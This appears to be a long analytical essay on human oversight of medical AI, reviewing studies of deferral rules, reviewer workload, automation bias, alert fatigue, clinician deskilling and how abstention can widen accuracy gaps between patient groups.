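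Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. Two comparison groups, one of early-career physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, took histories under the same restriction. More experienced physicians reviewed all the notes without knowing who had written them. AMIE covered 64% of the warning symptoms listed for each case, compared with 52% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 40% for the early-career physicians. The leading diagnosis was right in 82% of AMIE's cases, 63% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants', and 53% of the early-career physicians'. Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a complete text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

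The physicians' review added little to the diagnoses, even though the reviewers had the full transcript and more than five years' experience. Independent raters judged that the edits failed to improve the diagnosis in 93% of AMIE's cases and made it worse in 22%. The physicians corrected details that the AI had invented, but many of their edits only shortened its long notes. Vedadi and colleagues point out that the reviewers may have been writing for a different purpose from the one the raters had in mind. They also say that the study probably underestimates clinicians, who had no training in taking a history by text without giving advice.

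A different version of AMIE has since talked to real patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, report on 100 adults who chatted with it before an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care clinic. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it, but none had to. In three conversations the physician stepped in to add or correct something, once to rule out a possible emergency. The study excluded emergencies and mental health complaints, so it offers no evidence about suicidal patients.

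For 90% of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included the diagnosis in their records eight weeks later. Its first choice was right for 56%. Raters who did not know the source found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but they considered the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians' advantage in this clinic seems to have been more in deciding what to do about an illness than in diagnosing it, a difference that a deferral rule with a single value of e for "the doctor" would not capture.

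The handover often failed. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it. This did patients little harm, because they saw a clinician anyway. If the email had been the only warning that someone was in danger, the same delay could have been fatal.

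### The reviewers' workload

In the crisis service example, the classifier flags 517 conversations a day, and 18 of the flags are correct. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take about 86 staff hours a day. The service would need three to four people reviewing around the clock, without breaks.

Suppose the reviewers read each conversation, question the person, and correctly confirm 85% of those at imminent risk and correctly clear 90% of the others. They confirm 15.3 of the 18 correct flags and about 50 of the 499 false ones. The share of flags that are correct rises from 3.5% to about 23%, which exceeds even the stricter 20% threshold for sending help without consent. But the service still misses 4.7 of the 20 people in danger. The classifier never flagged two of them, and the reviewers cleared the other 2.7.

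The deferral rule has to weigh errors by the harm they do. A simple count would make the reviewers look worse than clearing everyone, because they are wrong about 53 of the 517 people and clearing everyone would be wrong about only 18. On the earlier scale, a needless dispatch does 1 unit of harm and a dispatch that reaches someone in danger averts 20. By that measure, following the reviewers does about 104 units of harm, compared with 360 for clearing everyone and 499 for sending an ambulance to all 517.

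Review therefore saves about 256 units compared with clearing everyone, or half a unit per flag, so it is worthwhile only if c is below half a unit. If a counsellor could do more good than that in those ten minutes by answering someone in the queue, the service should send its reviewers fewer flags.

The work also arrives unevenly. If five reviewers can handle 30 flags an hour and a viral post brings 60, 30 people are still waiting when the hour ends, and the last of them will wait another hour even if no more flags arrive. Sorting the queue by risk helps the people whom the classifier scores correctly, but it lengthens the wait for anyone in danger with a low score.

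Long hours can make reviewers less accurate. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. If the crisis reviewers' specificity fell by the same 11 points, they would wrongly confirm about 105 people a day instead of 50, and only 13% of the confirmed flags would be correct.

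Mou and colleagues designed a system that tracks an expert's recent accuracy and adjusts how often it defers to them. It did better than ordinary learning to defer at classifying photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, although the experts were simulated. In practice, such a system could measure the expert's accuracy only on cases it had deferred, and only if someone later checked the answers. If a radiologist made more mistakes because they were tired, it would also shift work to the software, when the hospital might do better to give the radiologist a break.

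### What a handover should contain

To design their review screen, Vedadi and colleagues interviewed ten outpatient physicians, who preferred the SOAP note, a format many clinics already use. It records what the patient reports (subjective), what staff have measured or observed (objective), what the writer thinks is wrong (assessment) and what should happen next (plan). The physicians also wanted the original conversation beside the note so they could check one against the other. After using the screen, reviewers complained that it gave them too few ways to contact the patient or escalate the case. Clinicians handing over to one another often use a shorter format, SBAR (situation, background, assessment and recommendation).

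More information can make a decision worse. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani et al., 2026) defines the value of a piece of information as the expected reduction in the reviewer's error from seeing it. When the value is negative, the system should leave the information out. In two experiments, letting software choose when to show people an AI's prediction worked at least as well as letting them choose for themselves. However, people seemed less willing to follow a prediction that appeared automatically than one they had asked for.

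The timing of the AI's opinion may matter too. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, gave 20 biomedical researchers the 30 findings from spinal scan reports on which a language model was least confident. Each person answered first. If they disagreed with the model, they saw its estimated probability and its best reason for and against the diagnosis, and could then change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they beat the model. The guidance helped them reach the right answer even when the model was wrong. None of the 20 specialised in spinal disorders, so a specialist might gain less.

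For the crisis service, these findings suggest that a handover should contain:

- the message that triggered the flag, the time the person sent it, and the conversation around it;
- what nobody has yet established, such as whether the person has a plan or is alone;
- the decision the reviewer has to make, for example whether to question the person, close the flag or send help;
- the deadline for that decision and the default action if nobody makes it;
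- a way to contact the person directly, and the name of a senior colleague who can take over;
- the system's risk score and its reasons, which the reviewer can open after recording a first opinion.

The software should also record when someone opens the handover. If nobody opens it within a few minutes, the software can alert a second reviewer while there is still time to act.

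## Whether the reviewer exercises judgement

The third premise requires the person who receives a case to judge it. Software can record that a reviewer opened a handover, but not whether the reviewer thought about it. A signature is also weak evidence of judgement, because a doctor who approves everything leaves the same signature as one who examines each case and agrees.

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary in which Davy van de Sande and colleagues name four conditions for real oversight. The reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The review fails if any of these is missing. In the second phase of the Utah prescription pilot, for example, the physician cannot intervene because the renewal has already gone out.

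Telling reviewers how reliable a system is can be harder than it sounds. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a commercial sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before any independent evaluation. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor who sees one alert at a time cannot work out these error rates, so the hospital has to measure them and tell the doctor.

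The four conditions make judgement possible but don't guarantee it. One way to test whether a reviewer is exercising judgement is to present a mix of right and wrong recommendations and compare the percentage of each that the reviewer rejects. The two rates are equal for a reviewer who approves everything, and also for one who distrusts all software and rejects everything. The more the rejection rate for wrong recommendations exceeds the rate for right ones, the better the reviewer is telling them apart.

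### What clinicians do when the software defers

Most simulations of deferral assume that when the software withholds its answer, clinicians decide as they would have without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine American states. The cases came from 45 real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinician decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions, or none.

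Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. A model gave every condition a score from 0 to 100. The researchers had selected 28 of its 135 predictions, and only about 10% of those 28 were right. Roughly half of the clinicians saw all the scores. For the others, the software replaced the scores for those 28 predictions with the message "the model defers to you" and displayed the rest. Before they could continue, these clinicians had to confirm that the message did not mean the model had ruled the condition out.

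The table shows what the clinicians did about the conditions in those 28 predictions.

| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the bad advice eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Clinicians missed 31 of every 100 needed treatments when they worked without AI and 42 when the AI deferred to them. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful mistake in these patients.

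They offer two explanations but tested neither. Clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the model had found nothing, despite the check on their understanding. Or the scores still on the screen may have drawn their attention. If the software rates heart failure as likely and defers on pneumonia, the clinician may attribute the patient's breathlessness to heart failure and stop looking, even though the patient has both. Clinicians also rated the cases as harder when the model deferred. A message such as "pneumonia not assessed: decide whether to give antibiotics" might work better because it states the decision that is still open, but this would need testing.

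Experience with decision support may help. Among clinicians who had used it before, missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37%, compared with 30% to 43% among the rest. But the experienced group was older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to separate the effects of experience, age and profession.

The result about missed treatments deserves some caution. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could account for part of the change. The researchers had also named diagnosis, not treatment, as their main outcome, and withholding the advice restored diagnostic accuracy almost completely, to 62% compared with 63% without AI. Missed diagnoses also rose, but the increase could be due to chance. The harm from showing wrong advice is better established because it appeared in both diagnosis and treatment.

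Deferral still gave the best results overall. On the model's other 107 predictions, 91% of which were right, clinicians made the correct treatment decision 76% of the time without AI, 81% when they saw every score and 83% in the deferral group. When the two sets of predictions are combined and weighted by size, the figures are about 73% without AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with deferral. These rough figures overstate the benefit of deferral, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, whereas a real system would have to estimate which of its predictions are wrong.

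### Following wrong advice

Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, can lead people to follow wrong advice from software or to overlook a problem because the software did not flag it.

In the best-known medical experiment, a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez recounts, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Even very experienced readers were clearly susceptible to wrong suggestions, but the size of the effect can't be generalised to ordinary screening, because so many of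 the later suggestions were wrong and no patient's care depended on the answers.

Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of how readers perform when the software fails to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. Still, the result resembles the missed treatments in Jabbour's experiment, because in both cases people seem to have been reassured when the software did not flag a problem.

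Training does not reliably prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given no deliberate errors. The advice on the other three cases was sound, so the gap on the flawed cases was probably about twice as large. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

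These physicians had the time, authority and means to intervene, since they had more than 12 minutes per case, did not have to accept the advice, and wrote the final answer themselves. They had studied AI in general but did not know how often this source was wrong. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

Automation bias may partly be ordinary trust in advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from AI or from a human expert. A hospital that replaced the software's advice with a colleague's would therefore still have some of the problem.

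People sometimes accept bad advice even when they are suspicious of it. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 68 people, 59 of them nurses, 21 short cases with AI recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. On average, participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones, and they rejected 16% of the correct ones. They learned after every case whether the advice had been right, so they could see that it was often wrong. This was a pilot study, and nobody checked the qualifications of the participants, who came from an online survey panel.

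Physicians did much better in a simulated intensive care ward in London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians worked in a room with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for six patients with sepsis, and then saw what they believed was an AI's recommendation. When asked whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it, they said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, a gap of 54 points. They said they would stop, or asked for a senior opinion on, 92% of the unsafe recommendations. When the nurse followed a script to persuade them to change the dose, they did so only 5% of the time.

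All four conditions were largely in place. The physicians knew that nobody had yet tested the tool on new patients, they were under no time pressure, and they could stop the dose or ask for senior help. But the test was easier than real work because the unsafe doses were extreme. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the results may therefore overstate how often physicians would stop unsafe advice.

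Even at these rates, most of the recommendations the reviewers stop may be safe. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe. The physicians would stop about 41 of those and about 275 of the 950 safe ones. Stopping a safe recommendation often does little harm, because the physician chooses a dose instead, but the hospital loses any benefit the software's dose would have brought.

### Ignoring good alerts

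Reviewers can also dismiss a system that is right. In Copenhagen, software analyses emergency calls and alerts dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests, so that they can tell callers how to start chest compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that showed or hid the alert at random. The main analysis covered 654 calls in which the software had correctly identified an arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest with or without the alert, although the software raised it some 20 seconds earlier.

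Dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of these arrests, which left little room for improvement, and Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of ten percentage points, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Across all the calls the software processed, it detected 85.0% of arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%. But only 18% of its alerts were correct, compared with 56% of the dispatchers' own suspicions, so dispatchers had grounds to doubt an alert. The software also gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes.

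If the dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent about 1,519 more ambulances, or 28 for each extra arrest. Acting on every alert is therefore the better policy if recognising an arrest during the call prevents more than 28 times the harm that sending a needless ambulance causes. That is plausible, because the patient's chances depend on someone starting compressions immediately, and the extra journeys would have raised the number of ambulances sent by only 2.7%. The dispatchers' scepticism was understandable, but patients may have died because of it.

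The form of an alert can strongly affect whether clinicians act on it. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, in neurology clinics that did not routinely ask patients about suicide. A model used each patient's records to estimate the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. In the 596 visits where the estimate was at least 2%, the system randomly either interrupted the clinician with a pop-up or only displayed a passive notice in the patient's record. Clinicians chose to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the notice. In the same clinics a year earlier, without any alert, notes recorded an assessment in 8% of comparable visits, so the passive notice seems not to have increased assessments.

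The pop-up was less successful than the clicks suggest. Clinicians chose to assess the patient in 121 visits, but the notes recorded an assessment in only 63 of them. In the other 58, the clinician may have assessed the patient without writing it down, or may have clicked the button to clear the screen. A hospital that counted clicks would report an assessment rate of 42%, but its records would support a rate of only 22%.

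The clinicians who ignored the alert may also have had good reason. The model's average estimate was about 3.4%, which implies about 19 suicide attempts within 30 days among the 561 patients, but none were recorded. Hospitals do not hear of every attempt, but the estimates were probably much too high for these clinics. Even so, asking patients about suicide does so little harm that it can be worthwhile at a far lower risk. The trial was too small to show whether the alert prevented any attempts.

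People respond less to alerts when they get many and most are irrelevant, a problem known as alert fatigue. Walsh and colleagues limited it by alerting clinicians in only 8% of visits. More accurate software brings a different problem. AHRQ, the American government's agency for research on health care quality, warns that when AI rarely makes mistakes, clinicians may grow less vigilant and miss the few that occur. Management can make some difference. At the Kenyan clinics that used AI Consult, visits with an unresolved red alert became much less common after coaching and feedback.

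### Insurers' sign-offs

American health insurers decide very large numbers of claims, often with a doctor's name on each refusal. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal company records, that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had already compared the patient's diagnosis with the tests that Cigna would cover for it. Cigna disputed the report and said that the program was simple software, without AI, that sorted claims for care patients had already received.

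The average time is a reported finding, but the conclusion that the doctors exercised no judgement is an allegation, which patients also made in a lawsuit. The average is consistent with doctors reviewing a few claims carefully and signing thousands of others in batches. Cigna could also argue that a claim plainly outside the policy requires no judgement. But nobody can open and read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so doctors must have signed most of these claims without looking at the patient's case.

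TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* quotes statements from UnitedHealth Group, Cigna and Aetna that AI does not deny care. Stacie Sutter, an executive at a company that handles billing for hospitals and doctors, told TechTarget that this is technically true but that the software determines which requests a clinician examines for possible denial. Her company has an interest in the dispute. If she is right, the clinician sees only requests that the software did not approve, and knows this. That may influence the decision, though Sutter did not accuse the reviewers of bias.

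None of this shows how carefully the reviewers at these companies work. Sutter wants insurers to publish how often they deny requests, how often denials are overturned, and how long decisions take, with separate figures for the requests that software sends to a clinician. An insurer could also send reviewers some random requests without revealing whether the software had approved them. If reviewers denied requests more often when they knew the software had not approved them, the software would be influencing their judgement.

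### Possible remedies

One remedy is to have clinicians record their own opinion before they see the software's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared this order with the reverse in a randomised trial with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians scored 85% on diagnostic cases when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% before any AI help. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine percentage points higher.

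This is weak evidence against committing first, because the AI's advice was mostly good, and good advice helps most when people follow it. The trial did not include deliberately wrong advice, and an independent opinion should be most useful against advice of that kind. The London physicians had committed to a dose before they saw the AI's, and most of them rejected the unsafe advice, but there was no comparison group. The participants in the small study of spinal scan reports also answered first, and the AI's guidance helped them even when the AI was wrong. So committing first is promising where wrong advice is the main danger, but it probably reduces accuracy a little where the advice is usually right.

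Explanations have a poorer record. In London, eye tracking of 19 physicians showed that they looked at unsafe recommendations 37% more than at safe ones, but looked no more at the explanations for the unsafe ones. They also did not turn back to the monitor or the chart to work out what was wrong. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. One reason, according to Sánchez, is that many explanations are approximations that a separate method calculates after the prediction, so they can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

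How easily the reviewer can check an explanation probably matters more than how detailed it is. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a scan and decide within seconds whether anything is there, but a physician checking a fluent paragraph in support of a rare diagnosis has to redo much of the diagnostic work.

A warning about a particular case may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, with errors planted in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light and score based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. But three independent models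 may spot planted errors easily. Language models often share the mistakes they make on their own, and a green light on a shared mistake could make the physician even less likely to notice it.

Hospitals could also plant errors themselves. Airport security software sometimes inserts the image of a weapon into the scan of an ordinary bag, to keep screeners alert and measure how many weapons they catch. Suppose a physician signs 200 prescription renewals a week and the operator adds five with a known, serious mistake. If the physician catches 30 of the 50 planted over ten weeks, the true catch rate is probably between about 46% and 74%. The operator could learn far less from 2,000 signatures. If the physician approved a planted renewal, the software would have to cancel it before it reached a pharmacy. It seems that no one has tested whether this would keep clinicians alert over months. The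 Choudhury pilot is not encouraging, since participants who learned of every error still accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

Reviewers also need enough time. AHRQ notes that automation bias is worse under time pressure and heavy workloads. Choudhury and colleagues gave one group of participants 45 seconds per case and another group no limit, but the two groups saw different cases, so the effect of the limit is unknown. A minimum time per case would be easy to enforce, but a reviewer could open the case and wait. Limiting the number of cases is more likely to work. The crisis service in the earlier example needed 86 staff hours a day to review 517 flags for ten minutes each. With 43 hours available, it could halve the time per flag or halve the number of flags. Fewer flags would at least leave time to question the person, and the service would know which conversations nobody had reviewed.

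### The dispute over clinician review

Two leading medical journals published criticisms of this kind of oversight in 2026. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarises an article in *The Lancet* in which Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human review works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". One reason they give is that clinicians lack the time and institutional support to question the software's output. In poorer countries, where one clinician may care for very many patients, they consider constant human review unrealistic and possibly dangerous. They want communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and the organisations that build and deploy AI to carry more of the liability.

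*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool rates it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's answer could lead to a needless biopsy. Rejecting it means writing a justification and reassuring the patient, and the doctor may be liable for the delay if the AI turns out to be right. The doctor formally has full authority to disagree, but the incentives favour agreement. A clinic could reduce the imbalance by requiring as much explanation for accepting a doubtful recommendation as for rejecting it.

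The case for clinician review rests largely on knowledge that the clinician has and the software lacks. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) assigns some oversight to regulators and hospitals, but says that much of it falls to the individual clinician, who presumably knows the patient and the setting. Critics accept that this knowledge is valuable but doubt that a busy clinician can use it to catch errors in a complex system many times a day.

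The experiments partly support both sides. Physicians in London who had time, authority and a clear way to stop the dose blocked five of every six dangerous recommendations. Such review is a useful second check on a thoroughly tested system but a poor substitute for testing, since one in six dangerous recommendations still got through when the doses were wildly wrong and conditions were calm.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a compromise proposed by legal scholar Nicholson Price. For now, hospitals and regulators would give clinicians clear and limited duties, with training and support, so that oversight does not crowd out their other work. In the longer term, regulators would evaluate some systems as tools that can operate without constant supervision, including in places with few clinicians. This would at least make regulators say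 openly which systems depend on a human check.

### When the AI does better alone

A more radical objection is that the reviewer may make the result worse. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians complex written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone also scored slightly higher than either group of physicians who used it, though the difference could be due to chance. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (*BMJ Digital Health & AI*, 2026) points out that such results contradict a basic assumption of medical informatics, that a person with a computer outperforms either alone.

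GPT-4 is an old model, so the gap may have grown. But other comparisons are less favourable to AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 did improve physicians' performance, but only modestly. In Jabbour's experiment, the model alone would have been right about 74% of the time, compared with 77% for clinicians who saw its predictions with the bad ones withheld.

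Written cases also suit the AI, because someone has already interviewed and examined the patient and decided which facts to include. In the Boston clinic where patients chatted with Google's AMIE, the AI's diagnoses were about as good as the clinicians', but its plans were less practical.

The objection is strongest against a rule that sends every decision to a person. If the software is right 92% of the time and the reviewer 76%, a reviewer who often overrules it will do more harm than good. A rule that sends only the uncertain cases to a person can withstand the objection, as it did for three of the five tuberculosis programs in Dhaka.

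### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on software may become worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on the screen. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which such software raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez also describes, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The difference remained after adjustment for other factors, but the researchers did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in unrecorded ways. Three months is also too short to tell whether the decline lasts, and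 nobody knows yet whether it occurs in other specialties.

If the effect is real, it directly weakens the safeguard, because when the software abstains, the clinician has to work without its answer. As the software improves, it abstains less often, so the clinician gets less practice. A system that uses the clinician's past accuracy to decide when to defer could then send cases to someone who is no longer that accurate.

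Sánchez proposes regular audits of how well clinicians perform without assistance. A clinic could switch the software off for a random tenth of its colonoscopies and compare the results from year to year. But if the software does find adenomas in an extra 14 of every 100 patients, the patients examined without it would be getting a worse examination so that the clinic could keep its doctors in practice.

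## Whether human review corrects bias

The argument's fourth premise was that the handover does not move errors onto particular groups. Many people also expect the reviewer to correct unfairness in the software.

Decisions are biased if people with the same need get different treatment because of their group, or if one group bears more than its share of the mistakes. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* applies a similar standard to clinical software, which should work about as well for one type of patient as for another. But unequal results are not always biased. Sickle cell disease is much more common among Black people, so a program that flags more Black patients for it may be treating everyone alike.

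### Three sources of bias

Software can be biased because its designers trained it to predict the wrong thing. The care-management algorithm mentioned earlier, which American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, treated past spending as a measure of need. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing its bias would raise the share of Black patients among those it selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Sending low-confidence predictions to a human would not have helped, because the software could predict a patient's costs correctly and with high confidence. Doctors helped decide who enrolled, but they corrected only a small part of the bias.

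Bias can also come from having little data on a group. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, point out that no cases among three people and no cases among 100 both give an observed rate of zero, although the first is very little evidence of the true rate. One standard correction estimates the rate as (K + 1)/(N + 2), where K is the number of cases and N the number of people. That gives 20% for the group of three and about 1% for the group of 100. O'Neill and Costello also sorted the people in an American census dataset into groups with identical recorded characteristics. Of the non-white people, 37% were in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of the white people. Clinical models' risk estimates are also less certain for patients with unusual combinations of characteristics, according to *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*.

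A confidence trigger can catch this kind of bias if the model's confidence falls when it has little data. The system then sends more of the small group's cases to human review, which spares those patients some bad predictions but makes them wait. If the model has merged the small group into a larger one, it may be confident in wrong predictions about these patients and never send their cases to review. The intensive-care models that Lechuga López and colleagues tested were often confidently wrong about less common conditions.

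The third source of bias is the prejudice of the reviewer who takes over from the software. A trigger based on the software's confidence cannot detect this prejudice, and every handover gives the reviewer another decision to make. Groups about which the software has little data are the most exposed, because more of their cases go to review.

### How abstention can widen a gap

In a hypothetical hospital, software reads scans from 800 patients in group A and 200 in group B. It misreads 10% of the scans in group A and 20% of those in group B. The hospital sends a human reviewer the 20% of each group's scans on which the software is least confident. Low confidence predicts errors well in group A but no better than chance in group B. The reviewer is right 90% of the time in both groups.

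| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Software's errors with no handover | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Scans handed over | 160 | 40 |
| Software's errors among those scans | 60 | 8 |
| Errors among the scans it keeps | 20 of 640 (3%) | 32 of 160 (20%) |
| Final errors after review | 36 of 800 (4.5%) | 36 of 200 (18%) |

The software's overall accuracy on the scans it keeps is 93.5%, up from 88%, but the gap between the groups has grown from 10 percentage points to about 17. After review, both groups are better off than they were with no handover, but the error rate for patients in group B has risen from twice that of group A to four times.

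The reviewer in this example has no prejudice, and the software sends the reviewer the same share of scans from each group. The hospital would find the problem only by checking the scans that the software kept, separately for each group. It could send every scan from group B to the reviewer. That would cut the group's error rate to 10%, but the reviewer would have to read 360 scans instead of 200.

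In 2020, Jones and colleagues tested abstention, in which software leaves some cases unanswered, on five datasets of images and text. Abstention tended to widen whatever accuracy gap between groups existed when the software answered every case, and it could make the software less accurate for some groups. When the models were about equally accurate for every group to begin with, abstention improved accuracy for all of them.

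The choice of confidence score also affects how often a model answers for different groups. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three image models on pictures of land birds and water birds, some of them placed on the wrong background. They used one threshold for all groups, set so that each model answered about 80% of the pictures. When they used a common score, the lead of the best answer over the second best, the models answered pictures from the worst-served group 13 to 22 percentage points less often than average. A different score cut this gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On a second dataset, of everyday objects in different settings, the same switch increased errors in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points.

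Sahoo and colleagues also compared each score with one they had mixed with random noise. Noise makes handover rates more equal across groups because it is unrelated to group, but it also makes the score worse at finding errors. For one model on the second dataset, the alternative score was no better than adding noise. A hospital that checked only whether it handed over equal shares of each group could therefore appear to fix the inequality by making its trigger less useful to everyone.

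Software can withhold predictions at similar rates for different groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) describes software that predicts how pupils will answer maths questions and withholds about a fifth of its predictions. It withheld between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender, but it withheld more for older pupils, probably because their questions were harder.

Researchers have proposed technical remedies. *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (2021) proves that abstention can improve performance for every group if the score satisfies a condition called sufficiency. Roughly, this means that a given score implies the same chance of each outcome in every group. The low-confidence scans in the example above broke this condition because the software had misread 37.5% of them in group A and 20% in group B.

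O'Neill and Costello propose a system that abstains only when the evidence rules out every possible answer. If 100 patients have identical records and exactly 50 have a disease, neither "disease" nor "no disease" is a defensible answer for all of them. For a patient in a very small group, the system relies on the broader groups that the patient belongs to instead of abstaining. This avoids penalising people for being rare. But if the small group differs from the broader ones, the patient gets an answer based on other people and no human looks at the case. They tested the method on data about income, reoffending and bank marketing, so its value for patients is unknown.

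*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that institutions could also abuse abstention by deliberately using it on people they would rather not serve. For example, an insurer could set its threshold so that requests for expensive treatment tended to count as uncertain and went into a slow queue, then call the delay a precaution.

### Withholding a prediction or adding a warning

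When a prediction is uncertain, the software's designers can withhold it or show it with a warning. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue against withholding. They consider lending and predictions of reoffending under British equality law, but much of their reasoning could apply to hospitals.

Withholding uncertain predictions means that some people get a decision made with the software's help and others get one made without it. If the model has less data on a minority group, members of that group get unaided decisions more often. They wait longer, and the result depends more on which official they happen to get. For example, two equally creditworthy loan applicants could go through different procedures only because the lender has more data on people like one of them. Withholding an uncertain prediction also discards information that may improve a close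 decision.

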